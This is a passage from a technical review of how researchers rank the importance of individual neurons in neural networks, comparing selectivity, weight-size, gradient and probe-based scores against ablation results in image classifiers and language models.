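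In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues adjusted for differences in scale by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. In 2019 they reported that this fails in networks with skip connections, which carry information past one or more layers. The later, squared score needs no such adjustment, so they used it to rank filters from all layers in one list.

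## How well do cheap scores predict the effect of removing a neuron?

A score that is quick to compute is a good substitute for ablation only if it ranks neurons roughly by how much damage removing them does. Researchers have checked this for scores based on how selectively a neuron responds, how large its weights are, how active it is, and what effect its gradient predicts removal will have. Gradient scores generally do best, though they agree only moderately with measured damage. Most scores become less reliable when a single ranking mixes neurons from different layers.

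### Class selectivity

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one kind of object. A "cat neuron", active for cats and little else, is easy to interpret, and one might expect the network to depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

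Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average across all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron responds to only one class. Computing it requires only a forward pass for each test image, without removals or gradients.

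Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron or feature map to zero and measured the change in loss. In a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons barely mattered. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, selective feature maps were no more important than unselective ones. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) summarizes the result by saying that cat neurons "were no more important than confusing neurons".

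The index gives a low score to a neuron that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and found similar results.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied selectivity without ablation. They added a penalty on average selectivity to the training loss, so that networks learned to classify images with less selective neurons. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while reducing accuracy by about 2%. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

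*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring". The training experiments show that networks can work with very little class selectivity. They don't settle whether selectivity identifies the important neurons in an ordinarily trained network, which might rely on selective neurons even if another network could do without them. Other kinds of selectivity may also behave differently. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing units strongly tuned to edge orientation did more damage than removing weakly tuned ones.

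### Mixing layers can reverse the correlation

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that informative neurons often matter more than others *in the same layer*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, and networks with four wider hidden layers on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they averaged the results over 35 or 50 networks with different random starting weights.

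Their scores included mutual information and a version of selectivity, defined as the largest KL divergence between a neuron's activations on any one class and its activations on all classes. They removed neurons cumulatively from the top or bottom of each ranking and compared the damage with that from removing neurons in random order.

When one ranking covered both hidden layers of the digit network, removing the neurons with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. The extra damage was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training. When Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU neurons, removing neurons with low mutual information usually did less damage than random removal, and removing neurons with high mutual information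 usually did more.

The two results are compatible because layers differ in both score and redundancy. First-layer neurons detect general features that are individually weak evidence for the class, so they have low scores. Second-layer neurons combine these features into more class-specific ones, so they have higher scores but also overlap more. A ranking of the whole network therefore puts many first-layer neurons at the bottom, and removing them takes away features the second layer depends on.

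The correlation between neurons' scores and the accuracy lost by removing them can reverse when layers are pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose three first-layer neurons have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points respectively. Three second-layer neurons have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between score and accuracy loss is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons.

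Amjad and colleagues use this to explain the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found. The explanation is convincing for small fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, but less so for networks built from filters. Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations layer by layer, and mixing layers can't produce an effect within one layer. Amjad and colleagues themselves summarize that work as suggesting that selective neurons may be harmful especially in shallow layers.

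The networks also differed in their use of batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues normally used it in their filter-based networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks trained with it. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) reports a third pattern, in which selectivity correlates strongly with importance in shallow layers, less strongly in deeper ones, and not at all on ImageNet. The evidence doesn't support a general rule, even within layers.

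One reason is that these scores evaluate each neuron in isolation. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on/off neurons that are in the same state for one class and in opposite states for another. The class can't be predicted from either neuron alone, so each has zero mutual information with it, but the two together determine it exactly. In another case, two neurons always have the same activation. Both get the same high score, although the network would need only one of them if that neuron's outgoing weights were adjusted.

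### The size of the weights

Deleting the smallest weights is an old pruning rule, and Hassibi and Stork objected to it in 1992. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of the underlying idea, that the smallest weights matter least, on image networks of different sizes. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results are about connections rather than whole neurons.

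The overlap test measured the change in accuracy when each weight was set to zero, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the 10% of weights whose removal had the greatest effect and the largest 10% of weights shared slightly more than 25% of their members. Chance would give 10%, so size carries some information, but nearly three quarters of the weights with the greatest effect were not among the largest. The true agreement may be higher, because removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes the ranking by effect partly random.

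The overlaps reported for smaller weights are hard to interpret. The overlap must average 100% across the ten size bands under the paper's formula, but no value reported for CIFAR-10 is much above 25%.

In the perturbation test, Chen and colleagues changed every weight in a group by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, adding a constant to the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 points. Adding the same constant lowered accuracy by 14.7 points for the next 10% and by 6.3 points for a random 10%.

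Dividing the largest weights by a constant had an even greater effect, 79.3 points compared with 3.3 for random weights. But division changes large weights more than small ones, so this test is biased towards the hypothesis. Adding a constant is fairer, and it still shows that the largest weights are unusually sensitive as a group.

The pattern was less consistent on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. Subtracting a constant from the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 15.7 points, while subtracting it from each of three bands of small weights lowered accuracy by 21.4 points. Chen and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs, and they treat the apparent importance of small weights as needing confirmation.

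For the third test, they set a band of weights to zero, held it there, and trained the rest of the network for 20 more passes through the data. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered after losing any tenth of their weights except the largest 10%. After losing those, both networks stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing.

Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%. When Chen and colleagues removed other bands within the top 10%, the networks recovered almost fully. A pruning program that protects large weights is therefore protecting only a few that the network can't replace.

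### Gradient scores in image networks

Sun and colleagues compared several scores for whole neurons in ResNet-32, a 32-layer network. They masked the output of each neuron in selected layers, measured the change in loss, and calculated its rank correlation with each score. For rankings that combined layers, they used either the raw scores or scores normalized within each layer. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The normalization shown is the one Molchanov and colleagues used in 2016.

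| Score | All layers, raw | All layers, normalized | Average within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| First-order gradient score | −0.16 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Hassibi and Stork's method | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Optimal Brain Apoptosis | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Ranking neurons across the whole network by raw weight size or raw first-order gradient score was worse than ranking them at random. Normalizing the scores made both correlations with the effect of removal positive, without changing the order of neurons within any layer. The correlation also depended on the normalization method. For weight size on CIFAR-10, it was 0.44 with one method and 0.05 with another.

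Optimal Brain Apoptosis, Sun and colleagues' own method, had the highest average correlation within layers. It accounts for interactions between parameters, but its advantage over the first-order score was large only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.42 and the first-order score averaged 0.41.

These correlations are moderate. If scores and damage both followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.44 would mean that the score puts about 65% of pairs of neurons in the right order, and 0.29 would mean about 60%. Guessing would get 50%. Such a score can help choose a large batch of neurons for pruning, but it's weak evidence that a particular neuron matters more than its neighbour.

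The results can be even worse in very narrow layers. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained ten small digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons, and measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each of the 150 neurons. None of the standard scores they tested had a statistically significant correlation with the loss of accuracy in all three layers. The average size of gradient times activation had correlations of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30 in the three layers, but −0.30 when they pooled the layers. The correlations were 0.24, −0.20 and 0.29 for the average size of the activation, and 0.36, −0.25 and 0.27 for the size of the incoming weights.

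These networks were a hard case for activation scores because most neurons were close to their maximum or minimum output on almost every image. Gradients also tend to be small near those extremes, even if removing the neuron would have a large effect.

Gutknecht and colleagues got better predictions from a neuron's *vulnerability*:

vᵢ = I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) / I(X; Y)

Here Y is the correct digit, X is the set of activations in the layer, and X₋ᵢ is the same set without neuron i. The denominator is the information the whole layer carries about the digit. The numerator is the part of that information that is lost without neuron i because no combination of the other neurons supplies it. Vulnerability correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers, and at 0.72 when the layers were pooled.

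Vulnerability takes the other neurons in the layer into account, unlike the scores in Amjad and colleagues' study. This also limits its use in wide layers, where the other neurons can usually supply the information that any one neuron carries. In an image-reconstruction network with layers of up to 2,048 activations, Gutknecht and colleagues found that average vulnerability was zero in every layer, apart from numerical error. Since vulnerability can't be negative, every neuron in those layers scored zero, so the score couldn't rank them.

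Scores can also rank neurons correctly but be wrong about how much removing them will change the output. Shrikumar and colleagues measured this error in their 2018 study of neuron scores. For each digit image, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image, and set those neurons to their all-black values. They calculated the error as the absolute difference between the actual change in output and the sum of the neurons' scores.

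| Method | Average error, first filter layer | Average error, second filter layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient times difference from the black image | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, simpler rule throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The output was the logit of the top class minus the average logit. The errors show which method came closest, but not how large the mistakes were relative to the actual changes in the output. Conductance did no better than a single gradient, and using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't help. Conductance is guaranteed to match the effect of resetting a whole layer, but that guarantee doesn't cover this test, which reset only a tenth of a layer.

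DeepLIFT's advantage came from a second rule, which it applies by default in the fully connected layers. This rule is designed for cases where both integrated gradients and the simpler rule fail. The single gradient happened to work about as well as conductance here, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against taking that as a recommendation, because the single gradient can fail badly when neurons are saturated.

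### Gradients and activations in a language model

Shilov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison for language models, trying eight scores on Llama-3.1-8B. For each score, they selected the five highest-ranked neurons in every layer on a large set of prompts and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested the groups on 852,263 prompts. Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one group passes both the removal and retention tests described earlier, and so counts as necessary and sufficient.

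| Score used to select neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 9.94% |
| Gradient times standardized activation | 9.04% |
| Gradient times activation, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Gradient times activation, for the lead of the top token over the second | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled groups, for comparison* | *2.91%* |
| Activation size times size of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
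| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation | 2.53% |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the gradients are of the log probability of the model's top prediction. None of the scores depend on the sign of the gradient.

Gradients alone gave more than twice the coverage of activations alone, and multiplying the two raised coverage by more than another 50%. The product includes both how far the neuron is from zero, which the gradient leaves out, and how the prediction responds to the neuron, which activation size leaves out. Adding the size of the outgoing weights barely improved the activation score, probably because weight size doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron's output.

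The three scores without a gradient did slightly worse than the shuffled groups, but this doesn't mean they are worse than choosing neurons at random. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by exchanging neurons, within each layer, between groups found with gradient times activation, so the shuffled groups still contained neurons that the best score had selected.

The comparison shows which scores provide better candidates to the same procedure. A coverage of 9.94% doesn't mean that the score is right only a tenth of the time, because coverage also depends on how neurons are grouped and on whether a small group controls the prediction.

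Shilov and colleagues also checked the score against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic by another method. They ranked the neurons in layer 18 by average gradient times activation and took the top 40. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons on addition prompts and 14 of 15 on questions about weekdays. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would contain fewer than one of the 28 on average. But 23 of the top 40 for addition were not on the earlier list, so the score is better at narrowing a search than at identifying the exact set.

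### Is single-neuron ablation the right yardstick?

These comparisons favour scores that include a gradient of the output, which carry causal information but need a correction for differences between layers. Weight size is useful mainly for neurons with extremely large weights, and there is little evidence that activation size measures importance. Selectivity and mutual information can help within a layer, but only in some networks. Most of this evidence comes from checking scores against the effect of removing one neuron at a time, a measurement that has its own problems.

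The measured damage from removing a neuron can be very noisy. Chen and colleagues found this with single weights, and Mishra's single-neuron scores barely agreed between two halves of the data. If measured damage is that unstable, even a perfect score will correlate weakly with it.

A neuron's measured importance also depends on which outcome is tested. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. Amjad and colleagues report that removing the ten most informative neurons for a class from one layer of the image network AlexNet reduced detection of that class by more than 40% on average. The same neurons could appear unimportant in a test based on overall accuracy.

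Damage also depends on how well the later layers work without the neuron. Gutknecht and colleagues show that the increase in loss equals the information about the answer that is lost with the neuron plus the extra error from later weights not being adjusted to the remaining neurons. Removing a neuron that carries no unique information may still do damage, because training set the later weights with that neuron in place. Retraining after removal, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this extra error.

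Redundancy causes the opposite error. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a researcher who removes one of several interchangeable neurons and sees no damage could wrongly conclude that the information they carry is unimportant. In the three-neuron example above, gradient times activation agrees perfectly with single ablation because both miss a and b. The Shapley value would agree less well with single ablation, even though it is the only one of the three measures that shows the pair matters. A high correlation with single-neuron ablation can therefore mean that a score fails in the same cases as ablation.

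Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively for this reason. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to make the network unable to classify images, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance.

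## Does a neuron that encodes a property also contribute to the prediction?

A neuron that encodes a property does not necessarily contribute to the prediction. A probe can show that a neuron's activation indicates whether a noun is singular or plural, but the network may never use that neuron to choose between "is" and "are". Researchers who have ranked neurons both by what they encode and by how much they affect the output have usually found that the two lists only partly overlap.

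### How a probe ranks neurons

To rank neurons for grammatical number, a researcher runs sentences through a network, records the activations at each noun, and labels the noun singular or plural. A linear classifier, called a probe, then learns one weight per neuron so that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. The researcher ranks the neurons by the absolute size of their weights, and no step in this procedure uses the network's own output.

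Dalvi and colleagues trained their probes by minimizing

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where lᵢ is the correct label for word xᵢ and θ is the list of the probe's weights. The sum over words is the ordinary classification loss. The other two terms, together called an elastic net, penalize the absolute size of the weights (the lasso penalty) and their squared size (the ridge penalty). The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strong each penalty is.

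The choice of penalty affects the ranking when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose neurons a and b always have the same activation, and their weights in the probe must add up to 2. The lasso penalty is 2 however the weight is divided between them. The ridge penalty is 4 if a gets all of it and 2 if a and b get 1 each, so it is lowest when the weight is split evenly. A third neuron with a weight of 1.5 would rank below a if a had all the weight, but above both a and b if they split it evenly. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties to find single specialized neurons without dropping whole groups of correlated ones.

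Accuracy is little help in choosing between such rankings. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons. These features are directions in activation space, learned by a second network so that only a few are active at a time. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength they tried, but the overlap (Jaccard index) between the top 30 features with and without a penalty fell from 0.62 for the weakest penalty to 0.07 for the strongest.

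Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking by keeping only the top or bottom neurons, setting the rest to zero, and measuring the probe's accuracy. They also trained new probes on the kept neurons alone. With all neurons, the probe identified the part of speech correctly for 93.5% of English words, using activations from a translation model.

| Neurons kept | Original probe, top | Original probe, bottom | Retrained probe, top | Retrained probe, bottom |
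|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The gap for the original probe is large partly because the bottom neurons are the ones to which this probe gives small weights, so it makes little use of them. Retraining is a fairer test, and it reduces the gap at 10% from 54 points to 8.5. The top neurons carry more information about parts of speech, but the bottom ones carry a lot too.

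A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, without using any neurons, is 91.6% accurate, which is higher than any of the retrained probes in the table. Much of what the probes learn could therefore be the identity of the word rather than its grammatical role in the sentence.

Dalvi and colleagues also zeroed neurons inside the translation model and measured the quality of its translations. For comparison, they used a ranking meant to find neurons important for translation, which scores each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in other models trained for the same task. Removing the top 50 neurons in that ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points. Removing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking did less damage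 than starting from the top of the translation ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. They didn't test a random order, so the results don't show whether the part-of-speech neurons matter more to translation than neurons chosen by chance.

### A good probe can make up for a bad ranking

A probe's accuracy on the top k neurons depends on both the ranking used to select them and how well the probe can use them. Antverg and Belinkov call the failure to separate these two factors the first pitfall of the method. To separate them, they paired each of two probes with seven rankings.

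Their Linear ranking is a slightly modified version of Dalvi and colleagues' method. Their Gaussian ranking comes from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, whose probe assumes that activations follow bell curves. It builds the list greedily, each time adding the neuron that most improves the probe's predictions. Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking, Probeless, uses no classifier. For an attribute with two values, it scores a neuron by the absolute difference between its average activations for the two:

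rᵢ = | qᵢ(singular) − qᵢ(plural) |

With more than two values, it adds up the differences over all pairs. The other four rankings were these three reversed and a random order.

The experiments used two multilingual language models, M-BERT and XLM-R, with nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. Combining language, attribute and layer gave 156 configurations. In almost half of them, all three rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat all three reversed rankings, regardless of the probe.

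In the other half, when the sets of neurons were large enough, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The better probe was sometimes the Gaussian and sometimes the Linear. A researcher who tested each probe only with its own ranking would have attributed the better result to the ranking, when it came from the probe.

Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with a control task that gives each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and is unrelated to the class selectivity of single neurons discussed earlier. Once the sets were large enough, the Linear probe was more selective in every configuration, with every ranking.

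Each probe still did better with any of the three rankings than with a random order, so the rankings contain information. But for small sets of neurons, the Linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

### Encoded information and used information

The second pitfall is to assume that the network uses whatever a probe can read. To test this assumption, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons inside the models and looked at which words the models then predicted in English, Spanish and French. A successful change would alter only the attribute, turning "makes" into "made" but not into "prepared".

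Setting neurons to zero hardly ever did this. In most configurations, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, didn't affect the output. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but most of the predictions were nonsensical punctuation. The rankings didn't differ clearly, and sometimes a reversed ranking did better than the original.

They had more success shifting activations from one value of the attribute towards another:

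hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ ( qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z) )

Here z is the word's current value, such as present tense, z′ is the intended value, and q is the average activation for each value. The coefficient αᵢ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons made 49% of predictions wrong. These errors include the 37% of all predictions in which only the gender changed, as intended. Zeroing the same 50 neurons made 1% of predictions wrong and changed none in the intended way.

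The table shows results for layer 12 of M-BERT. Each percentage is the share of predictions in which only the intended attribute changed, measured at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number in brackets is how many neurons had been shifted by then.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
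| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was generally the weakest here, although it had found the most informative small sets of neurons for the probes. Probeless had usually trailed in the probing tests, but it was the strongest in most M-BERT configurations and roughly level with Linear in XLM-R. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

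That conclusion is sound, but the test favours Probeless, because the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to its difference in means and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. For a two-valued attribute and a given number of neurons, no other ranking produces a larger total shift. This is the first pitfall again, with the intervention in place of the probe. The size of the shift also helps explain why intervening on the neurons at the bottom of the rankings had no effect on the output, since the neurons Probeless ranks last barely move.

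A coefficient of 8 is also extreme, since a coefficient of 1 would already move a neuron from its average for one value of the property to its average for the other. The experiment shows that changing these neurons can steer the prediction, but not that the model relies on them when it processes an ordinary sentence.

The failure of zeroing doesn't prove that the neurons are unused, either. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined a similar test, in which researchers delete the direction a probe has found (a weighted combination of neurons) and check whether the model still works. Jiang deleted the direction and trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe was as accurate as the first. In a small model that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, both probes were 100% accurate, yet the model lost close to a third of its accuracy on the task when the direction was deleted.

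Suppose two neurons both encode a property, and a probe reads it from the first. If that neuron is zeroed, the property can still be read from the second. The model fails if its later layers use the first neuron and works normally if they use the second. Because the property is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

Jiang then removed directions one at a time until no linear probe could do better than chance, though the procedure sometimes reached its limit first. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The models therefore used the property, even in some cases where removing one direction had barely changed accuracy. A property can be essential even when no single neuron or direction that encodes it is essential.

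### Is agreement between methods evidence?

If probe accuracy is a poor way to evaluate rankings, another option is to compare the rankings with one another. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) is based on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one.

They first showed that probe accuracy reveals little about the quality of a neuron ranking. A linear probe predicted whether a word belonged to a given part of speech, and guessing would be right half the time. The probe reached 92% accuracy with 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons and 95% to 98% with the top 100 from four ranking methods. The differences were larger with 30 neurons, at 81% for random neurons and 91% to 95% for the rankings.

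Fan and colleagues then compared six methods. Three train the same kind of linear classifier, with a lasso penalty, a ridge penalty or both. The others are the Gaussian method, Probeless, and a method that measures the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words that have the property. They scored each method by the average Jaccard index between its top neurons and those of the other methods. The scores below are for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and over sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

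| Method | Average overlap with the others |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.240 |
| Ridge | 0.177 |
| Matching active words | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| *Random neurons* | *0.021* |

The "over 60%" overlap between rankings reported in the paper's abstract describes only the best pairs of methods. Probeless and elastic net overlapped by up to 66%, and elastic net and lasso by up to 64%. Ridge never overlapped with another method by more than 29%, and Gaussian had no substantial overlap with any. The mean of the six scores in the table is about 0.20, which is about ten times the score for random neurons but corresponds to two sets of equal size sharing only a third of their members.

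The two figures may also use different measures. Fan and colleagues define the pairwise comparison as a plain intersection rather than a Jaccard index. For random neurons, a plain intersection should give about 4% and a Jaccard index about 2%, but they report a pairwise overlap below 3%. The pairwise percentages may therefore be Jaccard values too, in which case the two figures differ only because one includes the pairs that disagree in its average.

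Fan and colleagues acknowledge that voting can go wrong if several methods form a "lobby" that always produces similar lists. Half of their voters are versions of one classifier. They consider the agreement with Probeless more telling, because Probeless works differently. But the two approaches are closer than they look. Take a probe whose weights are all still zero, trained on N words, half of them with the property. The slope of its loss with respect to neuron i's weight is

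−(N/4) · ( average activation with the property − average activation without it )

A lasso penalty keeps a neuron's weight at zero until the size of the loss's slope with respect to that weight exceeds λ₁. If the penalty starts very strong and gradually weakens, the first neuron to receive a weight is therefore the one with the largest difference in means. Probeless also ranks this neuron first, unless the activations have been rescaled. The rankings diverge as the penalty weakens further, because the lasso also accounts for correlations between neurons. The two methods' agreement on the top few neurons is partly a mathematical consequence of how they work.

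All six methods also use the same information, activations and labels, and none measures a neuron's effect on the output. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that a neuron encodes a property, but it can't show that the model uses that neuron.

A ranking can also disagree with others and still be good, so choosing by majority vote can reject the best one. Dalvi and colleagues compared their translation ranking with rankings based on each neuron's variance or distance from its mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons were the same, yet removing neurons in the order of the translation ranking did the most damage.

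Rankings that don't use probes can also agree for uninteresting reasons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares ways of choosing 30% of the units in two language models. Attribution methods, including relevance propagation and integrated gradients, had an average Jaccard index of 0.63 to 0.68 with one another, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Simpler methods based on weights and activations reached 0.72 in the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.44 in its feed-forward layers. The paper attributes the higher figure to the size of the attention weights, which drove all of the simpler methods' rankings in those layers.

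Agreement between rankings is more informative when they rely on different information. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them, as measured by the gradient. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would predict 0.6, and the rank correlation was 0.10. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model changed its answer.

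| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The shared features had about twice the effect of the top features in either ranking. But the top probe features shifted the probe's output more than three times as much as the shared features did. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and its gradient ranking doesn't account for how active each feature is.

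Activity also mattered for the probe ranking. A fifth set, chosen by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and the strength of its activation, changed 17.6% of answers, more than the shared set did. It had only three features in common with the top of the ordinary probe ranking. The probe was useful for finding features that drive the model's answers, but ranking features by its weights alone worked poorly.

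### What later work has kept

Recent studies still use probes and differences in means to propose neurons, but often add a second test. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares three rankings, Probeless, probe weights and maximum activation, by masking the neurons each selects for a concept. Masking the neurons selected by maximum activation suppressed the target concept most, so Probeless's lead in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments doesn't hold for every intervention. With all three rankings, masking also harmed performance on other concepts.

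Researchers still use probes alone to study what a network encodes. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a lasso probe to select neurons that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then trained separate ridge probes on the selected neurons and on random sets of the same size, which avoids the first pitfall because only the neurons differ. About ten selected neurons were enough for the probe to work. Random sets also worked to some extent, but they fell further behind as the sets got smaller.

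*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings of neurons in five language models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from their prompt. Each neuron was a single dimension of a selected attention head's output. One ranking was based on how much zeroing a neuron lowered the log probability of the right answer. The other was based on how much the neuron's activation revealed about whether the prompt called for such a retrieval. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one model. In three others, the top neurons were different but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads.

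The neuron that came first in both rankings did not reliably indicate retrieval. Kadir and colleagues evaluated detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector using that neuron scored 1.000 on data like its training data but 0.535 on records from another source. In Qwen3-8B, a detector using the neuron whose removal did the most damage scored only 0.665 even on data like its training data, about the same as detectors using random neurons from the same head. A neuron can therefore contribute to a prediction without encoding the property in a form that a detector can read from that neuron alone.

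## Are the top-ranked neurons critical?

The most direct way to test whether top-ranked neurons are critical is to remove them and see whether the network still works. In several experiments, the network failed after losing a tiny fraction of its neurons. Removing thirty filters broke a large image classifier, and removing three or four units stopped some language models from producing sentences. These results are strong evidence that a ranking can find a set of neurons the network needs, but much weaker evidence that any single neuron is indispensable or that the removed neurons store the knowledge the network loses.

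### Thirty filters in an image classifier

Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters of Inception-v3 by Shapley value, using the sampling method described earlier. For each random order, their algorithm starts with the intact network and removes filters until accuracy falls below a threshold. It removes a filter by fixing the filter's output at its average over a set of images, and it never retrains the network.

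The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and measures the filter only while that interval contains the k-th highest score. Ghorbani and Zou set k to 100. On a smaller network, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling, so stopping early barely changed the ranking.

Inception-v3 classified 74% of test images correctly with all 17,216 of its filters. Its accuracy fell to 38% without the ten highest-ranked filters, to 8% without the top 20, and to chance level for 1,000 classes without the top 30. Removing 20 random filters made no difference to its accuracy.

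The random filters came from the whole network, whereas the top-ranked ones were more common in early layers, which supply basic features such as colours and textures to the layers above. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would have been a stricter control. The quality of the ranking also mattered. When Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

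Training with dropout should discourage a network from relying on a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou used dropout to train a face classifier with 2,976 filters. The classifier withstood the loss of top-ranked filters better than one trained without dropout, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

Which filters are critical depends on the outcome. Ghorbani and Zou also scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker who made tiny changes to images to cause a chosen misclassification. The rank correlation between these scores and the accuracy scores was only 0.3. Removing the 16 highest-ranked filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 74% to 67%. (An attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack.)

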